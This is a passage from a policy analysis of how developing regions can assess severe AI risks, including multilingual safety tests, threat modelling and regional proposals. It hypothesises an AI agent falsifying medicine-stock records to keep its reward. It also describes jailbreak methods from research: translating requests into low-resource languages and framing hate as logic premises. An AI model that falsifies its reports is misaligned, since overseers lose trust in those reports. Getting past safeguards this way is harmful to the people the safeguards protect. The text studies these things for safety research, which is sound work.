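The best-known objection comes from the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres. In March 2023, more than 2,000 people signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Gebru and three colleagues published a reply through DAIR (2023), the research institute she founded. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations but attributed its focus on hypothetical risks to "a dangerous ideology called longtermism that ignores the actual harms". Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a moral priority.

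Torres argued that if money goes into preventing imagined disasters, marginalised groups lose "because they'll continue to be ignored", according to an edited quotation in HOLO's *Émile P. Torres Critiques Elitist AI Safety Open Letter* (2023). Dylan Baker, a DAIR engineer, made a similar claim about regulators' attention in PopSci's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same hype*.

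In an article for the journal *First Monday*, Gebru and Torres went further and criticised the whole effort to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could do almost any intellectual task. They trace the effort to a set of ideologies with roots in eugenics, and argue that its supporters use the language of "safety" to avoid accountability. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan doubts that TESCREAL, their label for these ideologies, explains anything.

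A health ministry doesn't need to settle that dispute. It will get more use from the article's practical advice that researchers build systems for defined tasks, for which they can develop safety protocols. Anyone who follows this advice will be at least as suspicious of frontier models as the people who warn of catastrophe. A ministry might, for example, refuse to put a general-purpose chatbot in clinics and instead buy a translation tool tested on prescriptions.

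Researchers have tested part of the displacement claim. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Participants who read dramatic warnings about AI remained highly concerned about its present problems. The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* takes this as proof that the distraction claim is false. Hoes was more careful, telling the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not come "automatically" at the expense of present ones.

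Her caution is right, because the experiments measured what members of the public worry about and included neither officials nor anyone in the countries at issue. Displacement is more plausible inside a small ministry than in public opinion, because officials have to divide limited working time between issues, while a person can worry about both at once.

Still, there is little sign that catastrophic risk has pushed out other concerns in these regions. Catastrophic risks were the main omission from the African Union's strategy and Brazil's bill. AlgorithmWatch, a European advocacy group that takes long-term risks seriously, complains in *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) that longtermism and effective altruism receive "outsized resources". That may be fair in the United States and Britain, but in Latin America such work depends on a few small foreign grants, and it is hard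 to see what that money could have displaced.

### A model that passes every test

Liz Orembo, a researcher at Research ICT Africa, sits on the technical committee for Kenya's AI policy. In *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (2026), she calls concern about weapons, cyberattacks and deception legitimate. But she objects that international safety work measures these "model risks", which come from what a model can do, and neglects "deployment risks", which depend on who uses the model and where.

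She argues that safety rules depend on other institutions working. A company's transparency report changes nothing unless a journalist reads it, a regulator can investigate or a court can order compensation. Many rules also depend on reliable electricity and formal jobs that generate records. An informal trader with no payslips may have no way to show that a credit-scoring system misjudged her.

Orembo cites a finding by the UN's scientific panel that machines had mistranslated antibiotics as insecticides. Suppose a model refuses every request about pathogens, never deceives its testers and passes every other frontier test. Clinics use it to translate 5 million medical instructions a year into a language that its developer barely tested. If one instruction in 10,000 is dangerously wrong, the clinics get about ten dangerous instructions a week.

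In a country with good medical records, doctors might notice the pattern and have the system withdrawn within four weeks, after about 40 errors. In a country without them, families might blame the illness, and the system might run for three years and make 1,500 errors. If one error in twenty is fatal, the same system causes two deaths in the first country and 75 in the second. The 75 deaths exceed California's figure of 50, but California would not count them as a catastrophe because they don't come from a single incident.

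Orembo calls such slow harms "existential" for the people who suffer them. The word is forceful but blurs a useful distinction, since a country can withdraw a bad translation system, while a loss of control over AI may be irreversible. Her two categories also overlap. Help with making a pathogen is a model risk, but the number of deaths depends on laboratories, hospitals and public trust. Weak institutions are a reason to worry more about both kinds of risk, and strengthening them is often a response to both.

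### Gradual disempowerment and dependency

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a possible catastrophe that would look like an ordinary social problem for most of its course, with no attack or sudden takeover. They start from the observation that economies, governments and cultures serve people tolerably well. People bring this about partly deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, but mostly, they argue, by being needed. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, soldiers and clerks.

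If AI does this work better and more cheaply, people are needed less and lose influence. In the United States, wages account for about 60% of national output and household spending for about 70%, so people who lost their wages would lose much of their power over what the economy produces. The losses reinforce one another, because companies that profit from replacing people can use the money to lobby for rules that let them replace more. Eventually people might be permanently unable to influence events or even secure food.

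The paper's best real-world evidence is the "rentier state", a government funded mainly by oil or similar income. Such a government needs less tax from its citizens and tends to give them less say. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress. Progress has been fast since Kulveit's group wrote, but their argument depends on AI replacing people in almost every role, including nursing and farming, which is much less certain.

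This argument partly resembles accounts of economic dependency. In both, power belongs to whoever can do without the other side. A country that needs a company's model more than the company needs its market has little say over the model. *Bounded Sovereignty and the Control Tax* (2026) treats this unequal access as a condition that competition will not soon remove. Okolo and Raji describe countries compelled to adopt systems designed for other societies. This dependence can develop without anyone intending it. Each hospital that buys the best available foreign system makes a reasonable choice, but together these choices leave the country unable to manage without foreign systems.

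The two arguments differ, however, on who ends up with the power. In the dependency argument, foreign companies and governments hold it, while Kulveit and colleagues fear that eventually no human will. The remedies can therefore conflict. A government that trains a national model and uses it to replace civil servants becomes less dependent on companies in California, but it also needs its own citizens less. A government that buys a "sovereign" system from a foreign company may solve neither problem, because such products can hide continued dependence, as *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) warns.

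People who have lived under a colonial administration or a military junta may not accept that their institutions serve them tolerably well. "Gradual Disempowerment", by Kulveit et al., does not claim that present systems are just, but its account of people gradually losing influence still fits best where ordinary people have some to begin with.

The difference is clearest in tax. Suppose a foreign model replaces 100,000 call-centre workers who each pay $1,000 a year in tax, or $100 million in total. In the rentier scenario, the government taxes the AI's profits and no longer needs the workers. Here the profits arise abroad, so the government loses the $100 million, gets little or nothing in return, and can do less for citizens it still needs. *The Invisibility Hypothesis* (2026) describes a pessimistic scenario closer to this one. Rich economies bypass much of the Global South without exploiting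 it, and informal traders carry on but increasingly lose access to AI-run credit and insurance.

The two agendas also call for some of the same measures. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) concludes that much of the work of managing gradual loss of control would involve how a society adopts AI and whether it meets people's basic needs. A country without a frontier laboratory can do some of this work, for example by keeping enough trained clerks to run the benefits system by hand and refusing to automate decisions that nobody can appeal. But it can't change the general direction alone. Kulveit's group warn that countries that give up the economic benefits of AI may become weaker than those that don't.

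### How to spend $4 million

Suppose a country of 30 million people has $4 million a year to spend on reducing AI risks. The prices below are invented, but the choice is realistic.

| Measure | Yearly cost | Helps with everyday problems | Helps with catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident response team, on call day and night | $0.9 million | Yes | Yes |
| Continuity plans and drills in the main hospitals | $1.0 million | Yes | Yes |
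| Faster laboratory detection of outbreaks | $0.8 million | Yes | Yes |
| Two officials who follow frontier AI | $0.1 million | A little | Yes |
| Tests of medical and welfare systems in local languages | $0.6 million | Yes | A little |
| Appeals office for automated decisions | $0.5 million | Yes | No |
| Tests of open models for biological misuse | $0.9 million | No | Yes |

The whole list costs $4.8 million, so some of it has to be cut. The top three measures are the easiest to defend. An incident team could deal with both a mistranslated prescription and an intrusion by an AI agent. It would also open urgent warnings promptly, whereas one in Australia went unopened for 36 hours. A hospital that has paper forms, fuel for its generator and staff who have practised without computers can cope better with a power cut, a ransomware attack or a faulty update to an AI system. A laboratory that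 identifies cholera quickly will also be quicker to notice an engineered disease.

The case for these measures rests mainly on their everyday benefits. Suppose an engineered outbreak would kill 20,000 people in the country, and hospital plans costing $1 million a year would save a tenth of them. If the chance of such an outbreak is 0.1% a year, the plans save an average of two lives a year, at $500,000 each. If the chance is 1%, they save 20, at $50,000 each. Nobody knows which probability is closer to the truth. But if the same plans also save 30 lives a year during power cuts and cyberattacks, the cost falls to about $31,000 per life even if the chance of an outbreak is only 0.1%.

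These measures are seriously limited because they reduce the damage from a catastrophe without making one less likely. A hospital drill has no effect on a developer in San Francisco, and a plan for three days without computers would not provide beds for thousands of people with a new disease. This is the reason for the two officials, who could ask developers for their test results, read what foreign institutes publish and represent the country in a coalition. They cost so little that displacing other priorities is hardly a concern.

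The government has spent $2.8 million and has $1.2 million left. It can pay for the language tests and the appeals office, which together cost $1.1 million, or for the biological tests, but not for all three. The first two should take priority because a British finding that an open model can help to make a pathogen also applies in Malawi, whereas no foreign institute is likely to check whether a welfare system understands Chichewa or to hear a Malawian widow's appeal.

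That leaves $100,000 and doesn't pay for any biological testing. If ten countries shared the cost of one testing team, each would pay $90,000, which the remaining budget would cover. The arrangement would depend on nine other governments paying every year and on the team sharing dangerous results quickly without letting them leak.

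## How can a region assess severe AI risks under its own conditions?

A small testing team shared by ten governments could not repeat everything that the British and American institutes do, and it would learn more from tests whose results might differ in its own region. Ireri and colleagues, who proposed measuring economic catastrophe against a country's GDP, have developed the most complete method for finding such tests. They wrote it for Africa, but most of it would work equally well in Nepal or Bolivia.

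The method starts from harm that a region has already experienced, such as an epidemic or ethnic violence. Researchers trace how it happened and ask whether frontier AI could make such harm much worse. If it plausibly could, they build a detailed threat model and design tests based on it.

### Why a test result may not carry over

An evaluation measures a model under particular conditions, but people tend to treat the result as true everywhere. The paper borrows two terms for this mistake. The "framing trap" is checking a model's answers while ignoring the staff, infrastructure and social habits around it. The "portability trap" is applying a conclusion from one society to another, where it may mislead.

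An AI model that helps nurses decide which patients need urgent treatment might give bad advice in 2% of cases in a well-staffed hospital, where doctors would catch nearly all the mistakes. A nurse working alone in sub-Saharan Africa may have nobody to ask. The region has 1.55 doctors, nurses and midwives per 1,000 people, against the 4.45 that the World Health Organization considers necessary, and only 40% of its health facilities have reliable electricity. The model could also make more mistakes there, because only about 1% of the world's health data comes from African countries. In January 2026, the Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced plans close to this example, a $50 million programme to put AI tools in 1,000 clinics in Rwanda and other African countries.

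Testers can measure a model's behaviour in a laboratory, but to estimate the damage they have to study the clinic.

Failures also spread between systems. A power cut can stop water pumps, phone masts and payments, and a country with few backups feels the effects sooner. Ireri and colleagues accept that nobody can test every combination, but they want testers to choose more carefully which small fraction they cover.

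### Hazard, vulnerability and exposure

In this framework, a risk arises when a hazard, a vulnerability and exposure are all present. The hazard is the source of danger, the vulnerability is a weakness that allows it to cause harm, and exposure is the extent to which the hazard can reach people and systems.

The paper's example is malaria. In 1955 the World Health Organization launched a global campaign to eradicate the disease, mostly by spraying, with little adaptation to local conditions. The campaign succeeded in many regions but failed in Africa. The hazard was the same, but many African countries had weak health services and large populations at risk. Money went into eradication while clinics struggled to treat existing patients. In some places, reducing cases might have been better than trying to eliminate the disease.

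An engineered pathogen would be the same hazard in Oslo and Kinshasa, but the cities' vulnerability would differ because one has more laboratories that can identify an unknown disease. Their exposure would also differ because their residents live at different densities and travel by different routes. The paper gives no formula for combining hazard, vulnerability and exposure, so two careful teams could rank the same risks differently.

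### Five per cent of what?

Ireri and colleagues call a risk "severe" only if it could lead to "critical harm". Their main threshold for such harm is the death or grave injury of thousands of people over several months, or economic losses of 5% of a country's annual GDP. They compare the casualty figure with recent African disasters, such as the crisis after Côte d'Ivoire's 2010 election, which killed at least 3,000 people in five months. They also say hundreds of deaths within weeks should qualify, but leave this out of their final definition.

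The economic threshold is simple to calculate:

threshold = 0.05 × annual GDP

The table applies it to two invented economies and to three real ones, using the paper's GDP figures.

| Economy | Annual GDP | 5% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| São Tomé and Príncipe | $822 million | $41 million |
| Small economy (example) | $12 billion | $600 million |
| Kenya | $130 billion | $6.5 billion |
| Larger economy (example) | $400 billion | $20 billion |
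| United Kingdom | $3.6 trillion | $180 billion |

The benefit of assessing risks under local conditions is clearest when the alternative is a threshold of hundreds of billions of dollars, like the one in OpenAI's safety framework. A loss of $200 billion would be about 6% of Britain's annual output but more than 150% of Kenya's. Kenya's economy would collapse long before the damage reached OpenAI's threshold for severe harm. Even California's $1 billion threshold exceeds the annual output of São Tomé and Príncipe.

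However, the relative threshold of 5% of a country's economy is lower than California's $1 billion only for economies smaller than $20 billion. An attack that cost Kenya $4 billion would use up 40% of its foreign reserves, which are $10 billion according to the paper. That loss would exceed California's threshold but not the one designed for Africa.

A threshold set as a percentage of national GDP can also miss a regional disaster. If a failure cost each of six neighbouring countries 4% of GDP, none of them would record a critical harm. The paper also scales financial losses to the size of a country's economy but doesn't scale deaths to its population. Two thousand deaths would be nearly 1% of the population of São Tomé and Príncipe, but less than 0.004% of Kenya's.

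Scaling the death toll by population would create a worse problem, because a thousand Nigerian lives would then count for less than a thousand São Toméan ones. The economic problems are easier to fix, since a regional team could set the threshold at $1 billion or 5% of GDP, whichever is lower, and add up losses across borders. Ireri and colleagues call their 5% figure debatable and expect others to adjust it.

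### Amplification and suddenness

Many disasters could cross these thresholds without AI, so the framework adds two criteria. One is amplification, which means that the harm would not cross the threshold without frontier AI. This criterion is adapted from the "but-for" test that courts use for liability, under which something counts as a cause only if the harm would not have happened without it. It is deliberately strict, so that scarce money goes where AI makes the most difference.

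The criterion can give odd results when AI only changes how likely an event is. If AI raises the yearly chance of a successful attack on a port from 1% to 3%, it accounts for two-thirds of the risk, and the port meets the criterion. If AI raises the chance of an attack on a dam from 6% to 10%, it accounts for only 40% of the risk, and the dam does not meet the criterion, even though AI has raised the probability by twice as many percentage points. A team with money for only one study should probably choose the dam.

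Suddenness means the harm comes too quickly for people and institutions to cope in the usual ways. A thousand deaths spread over ten years would not qualify. This criterion excludes gradual disempowerment, as well as a medical translation system that kills a few patients a month. The authors treat such harms as effects of AI on society that need other methods, which is reasonable as long as somebody is responsible for applying those methods. The framework also concentrates on AI making known dangers worse, and the authors say it does not cover entirely new ones.

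### Four methods and difficult conditions

A threat model describes who or what could cause harm, by what steps, and where someone could stop it. Ireri and colleagues discuss four standard ways to build one.

Reference class forecasting starts from similar past events. An analyst might find that three of the region's last ten major grid failures shut down hospitals, start with a 30% chance that the next one will too, and then adjust that estimate for how AI changes the risk. The method needs little more than desk research and counters the tendency to assume things will go well. It works badly when records are poor or the threat is new.

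Structured expert elicitation turns experts' judgements into probabilities, giving more weight to people who did well on test questions with known answers. For Africa, the paper suggests that AI specialists, who may be abroad, estimate what a model will be able to do, while local health officials or conflict analysts estimate what would follow. If the AI specialists give a 10% chance that a model will soon be able to help with a certain attack, and the local experts give a 20% chance that this would lead to mass casualties, the combined estimate is 2%. The result depends heavily on who counts as an expert.

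In scenario planning, a group describes several plausible futures and checks whether its plans would work in each. The exercise is cheap and can include people with no technical training. It doesn't produce probabilities and is poorly suited to analyzing slow decline.

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) treats safety as a problem of control. Analysts look for ways people or machines could give the wrong command, or no command, even if every part works as designed. STPA takes more time than the other methods and requires detailed knowledge of the system.

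The paper then matches methods to conditions that are common in Africa.

| Condition | Suggested method | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| Little money | Reference class forecasting and scenario planning | Start with quick assessments and go deeper only on the most severe risks |
| Poor connectivity | Scenario planning | Trace how AI harms reach people who are offline, and hold workshops in person |
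| Few AI specialists | Expert elicitation | Combine outside technical estimates with local knowledge |
| Weak state capacity | STPA | Allow for warnings that nobody acts on |
| Armed conflict | A mix of methods | Include grievances, outside support for armed groups and distrust of the security forces |

The advice on connectivity guards against the easy assumption that a village without internet access is safe from AI. A radio presenter can read out a rumour that a model wrote, and an aid agency abroad can use a model to decide where food goes.

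For weak states, the paper recommends discounting any safeguard that depends on official action by the chance that officials will act. If an outbreak warning would halve deaths, but the authorities act on only 30% of warnings, the expected reduction in deaths is 15%. In conflict zones, testers could check whether a model will write incitement that fits local ethnic divisions or help an armed group choose targets. The paper reports no trial of any of these approaches.

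### An attack on mobile money, step by step

*E-LENS* (2025), a paper on AI ethics, explains STPA's central distinction between a loss and a "hazard state", in which nobody has yet lost anything but a loss could follow. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) applied the method to a published safety argument about controlling an AI system and identified possible causes of failure that a less structured analysis might miss. Mylius also found that frontier AI companies did not describe in detail any structured way of identifying hazards.

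Imagine a country with a $12 billion economy in which one mobile-money network carries most wages, clinic fees and prepaid electricity payments. Criminals use an AI agent to find a flaw in the network's software and send customers' money abroad.

1. The analysts define the losses they want to prevent: more than $600 million in damage, or hundreds of deaths within weeks.
2. They identify the hazards. The network might carry out transfers that customers did not authorise, or it might stop working for more than a day.
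3. They draw the control structure. Software watches for unusual transfers and alerts a control room, where staff can freeze the network. The central bank can order a freeze or end one. Shopkeepers who exchange cash report problems by phone.
4. They list the ways in which a freeze could be unsafe. Staff might never order it, order it when nothing is wrong, order it too late or lift it too soon.
5. They ask why each of these might happen. A freeze might come late because the control room's internet connection has failed, because the night shift needs permission from a manager who is asleep, or because the attackers' agent has sent thousands of false complaints that bury the real alert.
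6. They turn the causes into requirements. The night shift gets authority to freeze transfers, for example, and the software freezes them by itself if it loses contact with the control room.

In this rough example, whether the harm becomes severe depends most on how quickly staff freeze transfers. The economy produces about $33 million a day. If a network shutdown destroys 40% of that, it costs $13 million a day and would have to last 46 days to reach the $600 million threshold for severe harm. If the thieves also take $20 million an hour and staff need 17 hours to freeze transfers, $340 million is gone, and a 20-day shutdown brings the total to $600 million. If staff freeze transfers within two hours, the thieves get $40 million and the shutdown would have to last 43 days.

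A false alarm would cost a little over $500,000 an hour, far less than the thieves would take. On these figures alone, staff should freeze transfers even if they see only a one-in-thirty chance that the attack is real. But a freeze also stops patients from paying for treatment, so the clinics need a way to treat people on credit.

Next, the team can test the model by giving security specialists an isolated copy of the network's software and measuring how long they take to find a serious flaw, with and without the model. If they find one in two days with the model and fail in two months without it, the attack probably meets the amplification criterion. The team can repeat the exercise with the control room offline for four hours. All this depends on the network's owner sharing its software and plans, which a private company may refuse. The team would also need another method to judge how likely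 the attack is, because STPA doesn't estimate probability.

### Would a model misbehave differently in Africa?

Besides the misuse of AI, Ireri and colleagues consider whether Africa could produce its own kinds of misalignment, in which a model pursues something other than what people intended. They conclude that Africa is more likely to expose failures that could occur anywhere than to create ones unique to the region.

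They reach this conclusion by dividing training into three parts. The mathematical procedure that adjusts a model is the same in Lagos as in London, so a model that learns to exploit loopholes in how its trainers score it will do so in both cities. The architecture is also the same, because African developers use the same basic designs as everyone else. The data differ, but they argue that African data belong to the same range of human behaviour as other data. Problems arise when the conditions in use differ from those in training, which is known as distributional shift.

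An AI agent might be trained to manage a hospital's medicine stocks in a simulation where every delivery arrives, with a reward whenever the records show full shelves. In a country where fuel shortages stop deliveries, the agent may falsify the records to keep them showing full shelves. The shortage would expose a flaw present from the start, because the agent always aimed to keep the records full rather than the shelves. A rich country might discover the same flaw only years later, when a war or an earthquake interrupts deliveries.

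The argument is theoretical, and the claim that all human data come from one underlying distribution is too imprecise to prove much. Still, the argument implies that a regional team does not need its own theory of misalignment. The team can add power cuts, missing data and scarce supplies to existing tests, and developers everywhere would have reason to read the results.

The paper's own example is closer to misuse, with someone designing a toxic agent using a model that has biological skills but whose safety training fails in some languages. Researchers have much more evidence about language than about any other local condition.

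### Safeguards in less-served languages

Developers mainly use English when training models to refuse harmful requests. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) cites a survey in which 113 of 144 safety datasets were in English only. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 studies, found weaker protection in languages with little digital text. It describes a 2023 experiment in which researchers got past GPT-4's safeguards 79% of the time by translating harmful requests into such languages, compared with less than 15% for widely used languages. GPT-4 is long out of date, and the results for newer models are more complicated.

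#### Portuguese

*Safety Is Not Universal* (Brito, Rios and colleagues, 2026) presents MiJaBench, a Brazilian test of whether models protect some groups of people better than others. The researchers combined hateful statements about 16 minority groups with varied settings, such as history or science fiction, and one of four tricks for getting past safeguards. This produced 43,961 prompts, 25,981 in English and 17,980 in Portuguese, which they put to 14 models, collecting 615,454 answers. Three other models judged the answers by majority vote and agreed with human experts about 90% of the time on a sample.

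A single model's rate of resisting attacks varied by up to 42% depending on the group targeted. In both languages, models generally resisted attacks on Black people more often than attacks on disabled people. The differences between groups were smaller in Portuguese, where models resisted attacks on Black people 5 percentage points more often than average, compared with 12 points in English. The most effective attack presented the hateful claim as a premise in a logic exercise, and models resisted it only about 7% of the time.

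MiJaBench tests only hate speech, and Portuguese is better supported than languages such as Hausa or Khmer. The test is relevant to severe risk mainly where incitement could trigger mass violence, because an average score could hide weak protection for the group in danger. A region with different conflicts would need to add its own groups.

#### African languages

*TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models in seven African languages and sorted their answers into harmful answers, refusals and "deflections", which miss the point of the request. Averaged over 16 models, refusals fell from 78% of answers in English to 63% in African languages. Harmful answers rose only from 16% to 17%, while deflections rose from 6% to 20%, so the models often failed to help because they had not understood the request.

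That protection may not last. When xAI replaced Grok 3 with Grok 4.3, deflections fell from about 50% to 27% of responses on one set of Amharic prompts, and harmful answers rose from 13% to 18%. Newer models were usually safer overall, but in this case better Amharic seems to have made the model more useful to someone with bad intentions.

The test language and the translation method can both greatly affect the results of a safety test. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) found that four openly available models refused harmful requests 40 to 93 percentage points more often in English than in Somali, though it warns that a model that doesn't refuse has not always given a harmful answer. *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026) found that human translation raised the rate of successful attacks by 12% in isiXhosa and 313% in isiZulu compared with machine translation. A team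 that relies on machine translation may therefore overestimate a model's safety.

*AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) covered ten African languages and came closer to catastrophic risk. One of its ten categories, "systemic risks", includes sabotage of infrastructure and economic disruption, and was among the hardest for models to recognise in African languages. That result measures whether a model labels a request correctly, but a model can still refuse a request it has mislabelled. On safe answers, the best model tested scored 97% in African languages and 99% in English, while Llama 3.1 8B, an older open model, scored 32% and 76%. Organisations that run small open models to save money are likely to get the weakest protection.

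#### South and Southeast Asia

Southeast Asia has several safety tests of its own, but they mostly cover offensive or culturally sensitive content. *SEA-HELM* (2025), a broad test of language models for the region, began its safety section with toxic language in Indonesian, Thai, Vietnamese and Filipino. *SEA-Guard* (2026) covers eight languages. In one of its examples, leading safety filters failed to block a prompt that assumed all Indonesians are Muslim.

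*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the safety institutes' joint test in more detail. In all ten languages, both models stayed within about 10 to 15% of their English results. But in some, including Kiswahili and Malay, a model might open with a warning and then give part of the harmful instructions. The institutes also concluded that prompts need to fit the local setting, so literal translation is not enough.

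Safety tests translated into local languages can miss problems that questions about local systems reveal. In *Inspect India Evals* (2026), India's IT ministry tested five open models, and all five refused every harmful prompt that the ministry had translated into Indian languages. But their scores ranged from 20% to 100% on questions about India's own payment and identity systems, such as how to fake an identity check. A low score can mean that a model answered harmful questions or refused harmless ones, and the translated prompts revealed neither problem.

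#### Do any of these tests cover catastrophe?

| Study | Languages | Content | Catastrophic misuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brito and colleagues | English, Portuguese | Hate speech | No |
| Akinode and colleagues | Seven African | Ten kinds of misuse, such as fraud and hacking | No dedicated test |
| Azime and colleagues | Ten African | Ten categories, including sabotage of infrastructure | In part |
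| Vij and colleagues | Ten, including Kiswahili and Malay | Crime, privacy, copyright, attacks on safeguards | No |
| *Inspect India Evals* | Indian languages | Crime, bias, fraud against national systems | No |
| *SEA-HELM* | Four Southeast Asian | Toxic language | No |

*Apertus 1.5* (2026), the technical report on a family of openly available Swiss models, is the clearest exception. The developers ran spot checks for chemical and other mass-casualty weapons in several languages and found fewer refusals in the low-resource language they tested. They also tested versions with the refusals removed and found no recipe that was sufficient for making a weapon at home or that went beyond what is on the web. They left out making biological and nuclear weapons, which they considered unrealistic for the attacker they assumed, and concluded that the models were safe to release. The checks suggest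 that the gap in refusals between languages extends to the most dangerous subjects, but they provide little evidence about frontier models, which have much more knowledge.

If a model's safeguards are weak in isiZulu, an English-speaking attacker anywhere in the world can try to get around them by translating a request into isiZulu and translating the answer back. This often still fails because the model's answers in isiZulu are poor. As models get better at the language, weak safeguards in it become a problem for every country.

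### Testing on a small budget

Ireri and colleagues worry that African institutions can't afford to test the best models. They estimate that a project using 50 million tokens could cost $6,000 a month at $10 per million tokens. At that price 50 million tokens cost $500, so $6,000 looks more like the bill for a year of using that many tokens each month. Buying hardware is more expensive. They put a second-hand cluster for the largest open models at $40,000 to $300,000, and a machine for a medium-sized model at $4,500 to $9,000.

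Checking a model's answers by hand may cost more than generating them. Suppose a team gives five models 1,000 prompts in each of ten languages, and runs each prompt three times. That produces 150,000 answers. At 400 tokens per answer and $10 per million tokens, generating them costs $600. If native speakers earn $10 an hour and check 40 answers an hour, checking every answer once costs $37,500.

Automated judges would save most of that money, but they are least reliable in the languages where a region needs them most. Akinode and colleagues compared one model's verdicts with those of native speakers and found 80% agreement in Swahili, 61% in Yoruba and 57% in Amharic. Judges can also decline to give a verdict, as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did for 71% of the harmful requests in African languages when Azime and colleagues tried it as a judge.

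A tiered approach is a reasonable compromise. A cheap program sorts the answers, a stronger model examines the doubtful ones, and people check a sample of everything, including those the program passed as safe. If three speakers each check 5% of the 150,000 answers, the cost is about $5,600. The first step need not be expensive, since Azime and colleagues trained a filter for African languages that is competitive with models up to 30 times its size. Free software also helps keep costs down. India built its tests on Inspect, a free tool from the British institute, and ran compressed versions of open models. Compression saves memory but can change how a model behaves, so the team should repeat any worrying result on the full version.

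A team testing only whether a model refuses to help with weapons can cut off each answer after a few dozen words, so that the team never stores a usable recipe. This would miss any model that begins with a warning and then helps, so a specialist with secure equipment would still have to read some answers in full.

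## What would a regional risk-assessment agenda need to include?

A test result has no effect unless it reaches someone who must respond to it. Four published proposals, two for Africa and one each for Southeast Asia and Latin America, describe what a region could set up alongside its tests. None explains in any detail how a region would examine a closed model before release. Only the Latin American proposal would let a public authority withdraw a dangerous system.

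### Four proposals

Segun and colleagues propose a five-point agenda for Africa: policy based on human rights, an African AI safety institute, public education about AI, an early warning system with benchmarks for at least 25 African languages, and an annual forum for all 55 members of the African Union. The forum would run for at least ten years and publish a yearly report on risks, incidents and gaps in the rules.

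In the other African proposal, *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa*, Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo (2025) call on the Africa AI Council to convene a temporary group of experts at once, then set up a permanent regional task force, and later help countries create their own units. Smart Africa, an alliance of 40 countries, started the Council mainly to help economies grow through AI, and a summit in Kigali endorsed it in April 2025.

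For Southeast Asia, Chua and colleagues propose a Frontier AI and Emergency Risk (SAFER) taskforce under ASEAN. It would rehearse scenarios, monitor AI agents and help members agree on common positions. They rate catastrophic risk as highly important but only moderately urgent for the region, and would have ASEAN handle it so that national governments can concentrate on basics.

ORCG's *Latin America and Global Catastrophic Risks* was published before the EU adopted its AI Act. It covers pandemics and a sudden loss of sunlight, such as after a nuclear war, as well as AI. It focuses more than the others on the disaster agencies that would have to respond.

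| Component | Segun and colleagues | Wiaterek and colleagues | Chua and colleagues | ORCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Register entries | Not among the five points | Not in the main text | Regional assessments and periodic national reviews | Yes, in detail |
| Pooled testing body | African institute | Task force, then national units | Taskforce, with stronger countries leading research | No; a national AI body instead |
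| Access to models | Computing power, but not models | Through international networks | Computing power, but not models | No |
| Incident reporting | Yearly report tracks incidents | Not in the main text | Shared data on accidents and attacks | Monitoring, but no reporting duty |
| Dependency maps | No | Not in the main text | No | Monitoring of AI in critical infrastructure |
| Emergency plans | Early warning of fake content | Not in the main text | Scenario exercises | Yes |
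| Power to act | General call for legal safeguards | Safety standards, with no stated power | None for the taskforce | Withdrawal of unsafe systems |

The proposals agree on regional cooperation partly because some of the same people wrote them. Abungu and Wiaterek also worked on the five-point agenda, and Okolo co-wrote the Southeast Asian report.

### What 17 experts thought possible

There is little evidence about which of these things governments would accept. For a student project at the Geneva Graduate Institute, Ebner and colleagues interviewed experts and surveyed 17 diplomats, officials, technical experts, academics, campaigners and company staff. The respondents thought capacity-building, incident reporting and shared risk taxonomies (agreed ways of classifying risks) were the most feasible forms of cooperation, and sharing computing power and details of advanced models the least.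 That is plausible, since companies can agree on definitions without revealing secrets.

With 17 respondents, each person's answer shifts a result by about six percentage points. The team struggled to reach African experts, recruited few women, and got few answers to its open questions. Private companies were also under-represented. Fourteen of the 17 rated their concern at six or more out of ten, but people who answer a survey about catastrophic AI risk are probably more worried than colleagues who ignore it.

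Planners should be cautious about relying on the survey's ranking of risks. In the survey's combined ranking of severity and probability, military use came first, loss of control second to last and biological threats last. A region that based its agenda on this survey alone might never test whether a model can help someone work with pathogens.

The Latin American results rest on even fewer people. The main text doesn't give the number of respondents, but every percentage is consistent with nine. If there were nine, seven saw the lack of a regional framework as a constraint. Five gave a score of two out of five to the chance that AI standards would converge meaningfully within two or three years. The respondents split almost evenly over who should lead, mostly between CEPAL, the UN's economic commission for the region, and Mercosur, the South American trade bloc. Four rated the effectiveness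 of informal diplomacy, the study's subject, at two or below.

The interviews were more varied. One expert doubted that Latin America would ever coordinate its regulation and preferred to work through the UN, while another thought the lack of a regional framework allowed useful flexibility. One worried about armed groups using AI, and another thought people underrated the danger that AI could help make new illicit drugs. The case study covers Brazil, Argentina, Colombia and Uruguay, which are among the region's most digitally advanced countries, so its conclusions may not hold for Bolivia or Ecuador.

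### Putting AI in a risk register

National risk registers are the cheapest place to start, because many governments already have an office that ranks emergencies. An entry usually goes through four steps:

1. Officials write a scenario that is specific enough to plan for, such as a flood that puts a third of the capital under water for five days.
2. Specialists score its likelihood, usually from past floods, and its impact in deaths, money and disruption.
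3. The two scores give the flood a place in the ranking.
4. A ministry becomes the owner, writes a plan and answers for it.

AI complicates the second step. Suppose officials want to add an attack in which an AI agent cuts off the country's electricity for a week, at a cost of $2 billion. Nothing like it has happened, so they ask three specialists, who put the yearly chance at 10%, 1% and 0.01%. The ordinary average is 3.7%, giving an expected loss of $73 million a year. The geometric average, which some forecasters prefer when estimates are this far apart, is 0.46%, giving an expected loss of $9 million. If the flood has an expected loss of $30 million, which emergency ranks higher depends on which average officials use.

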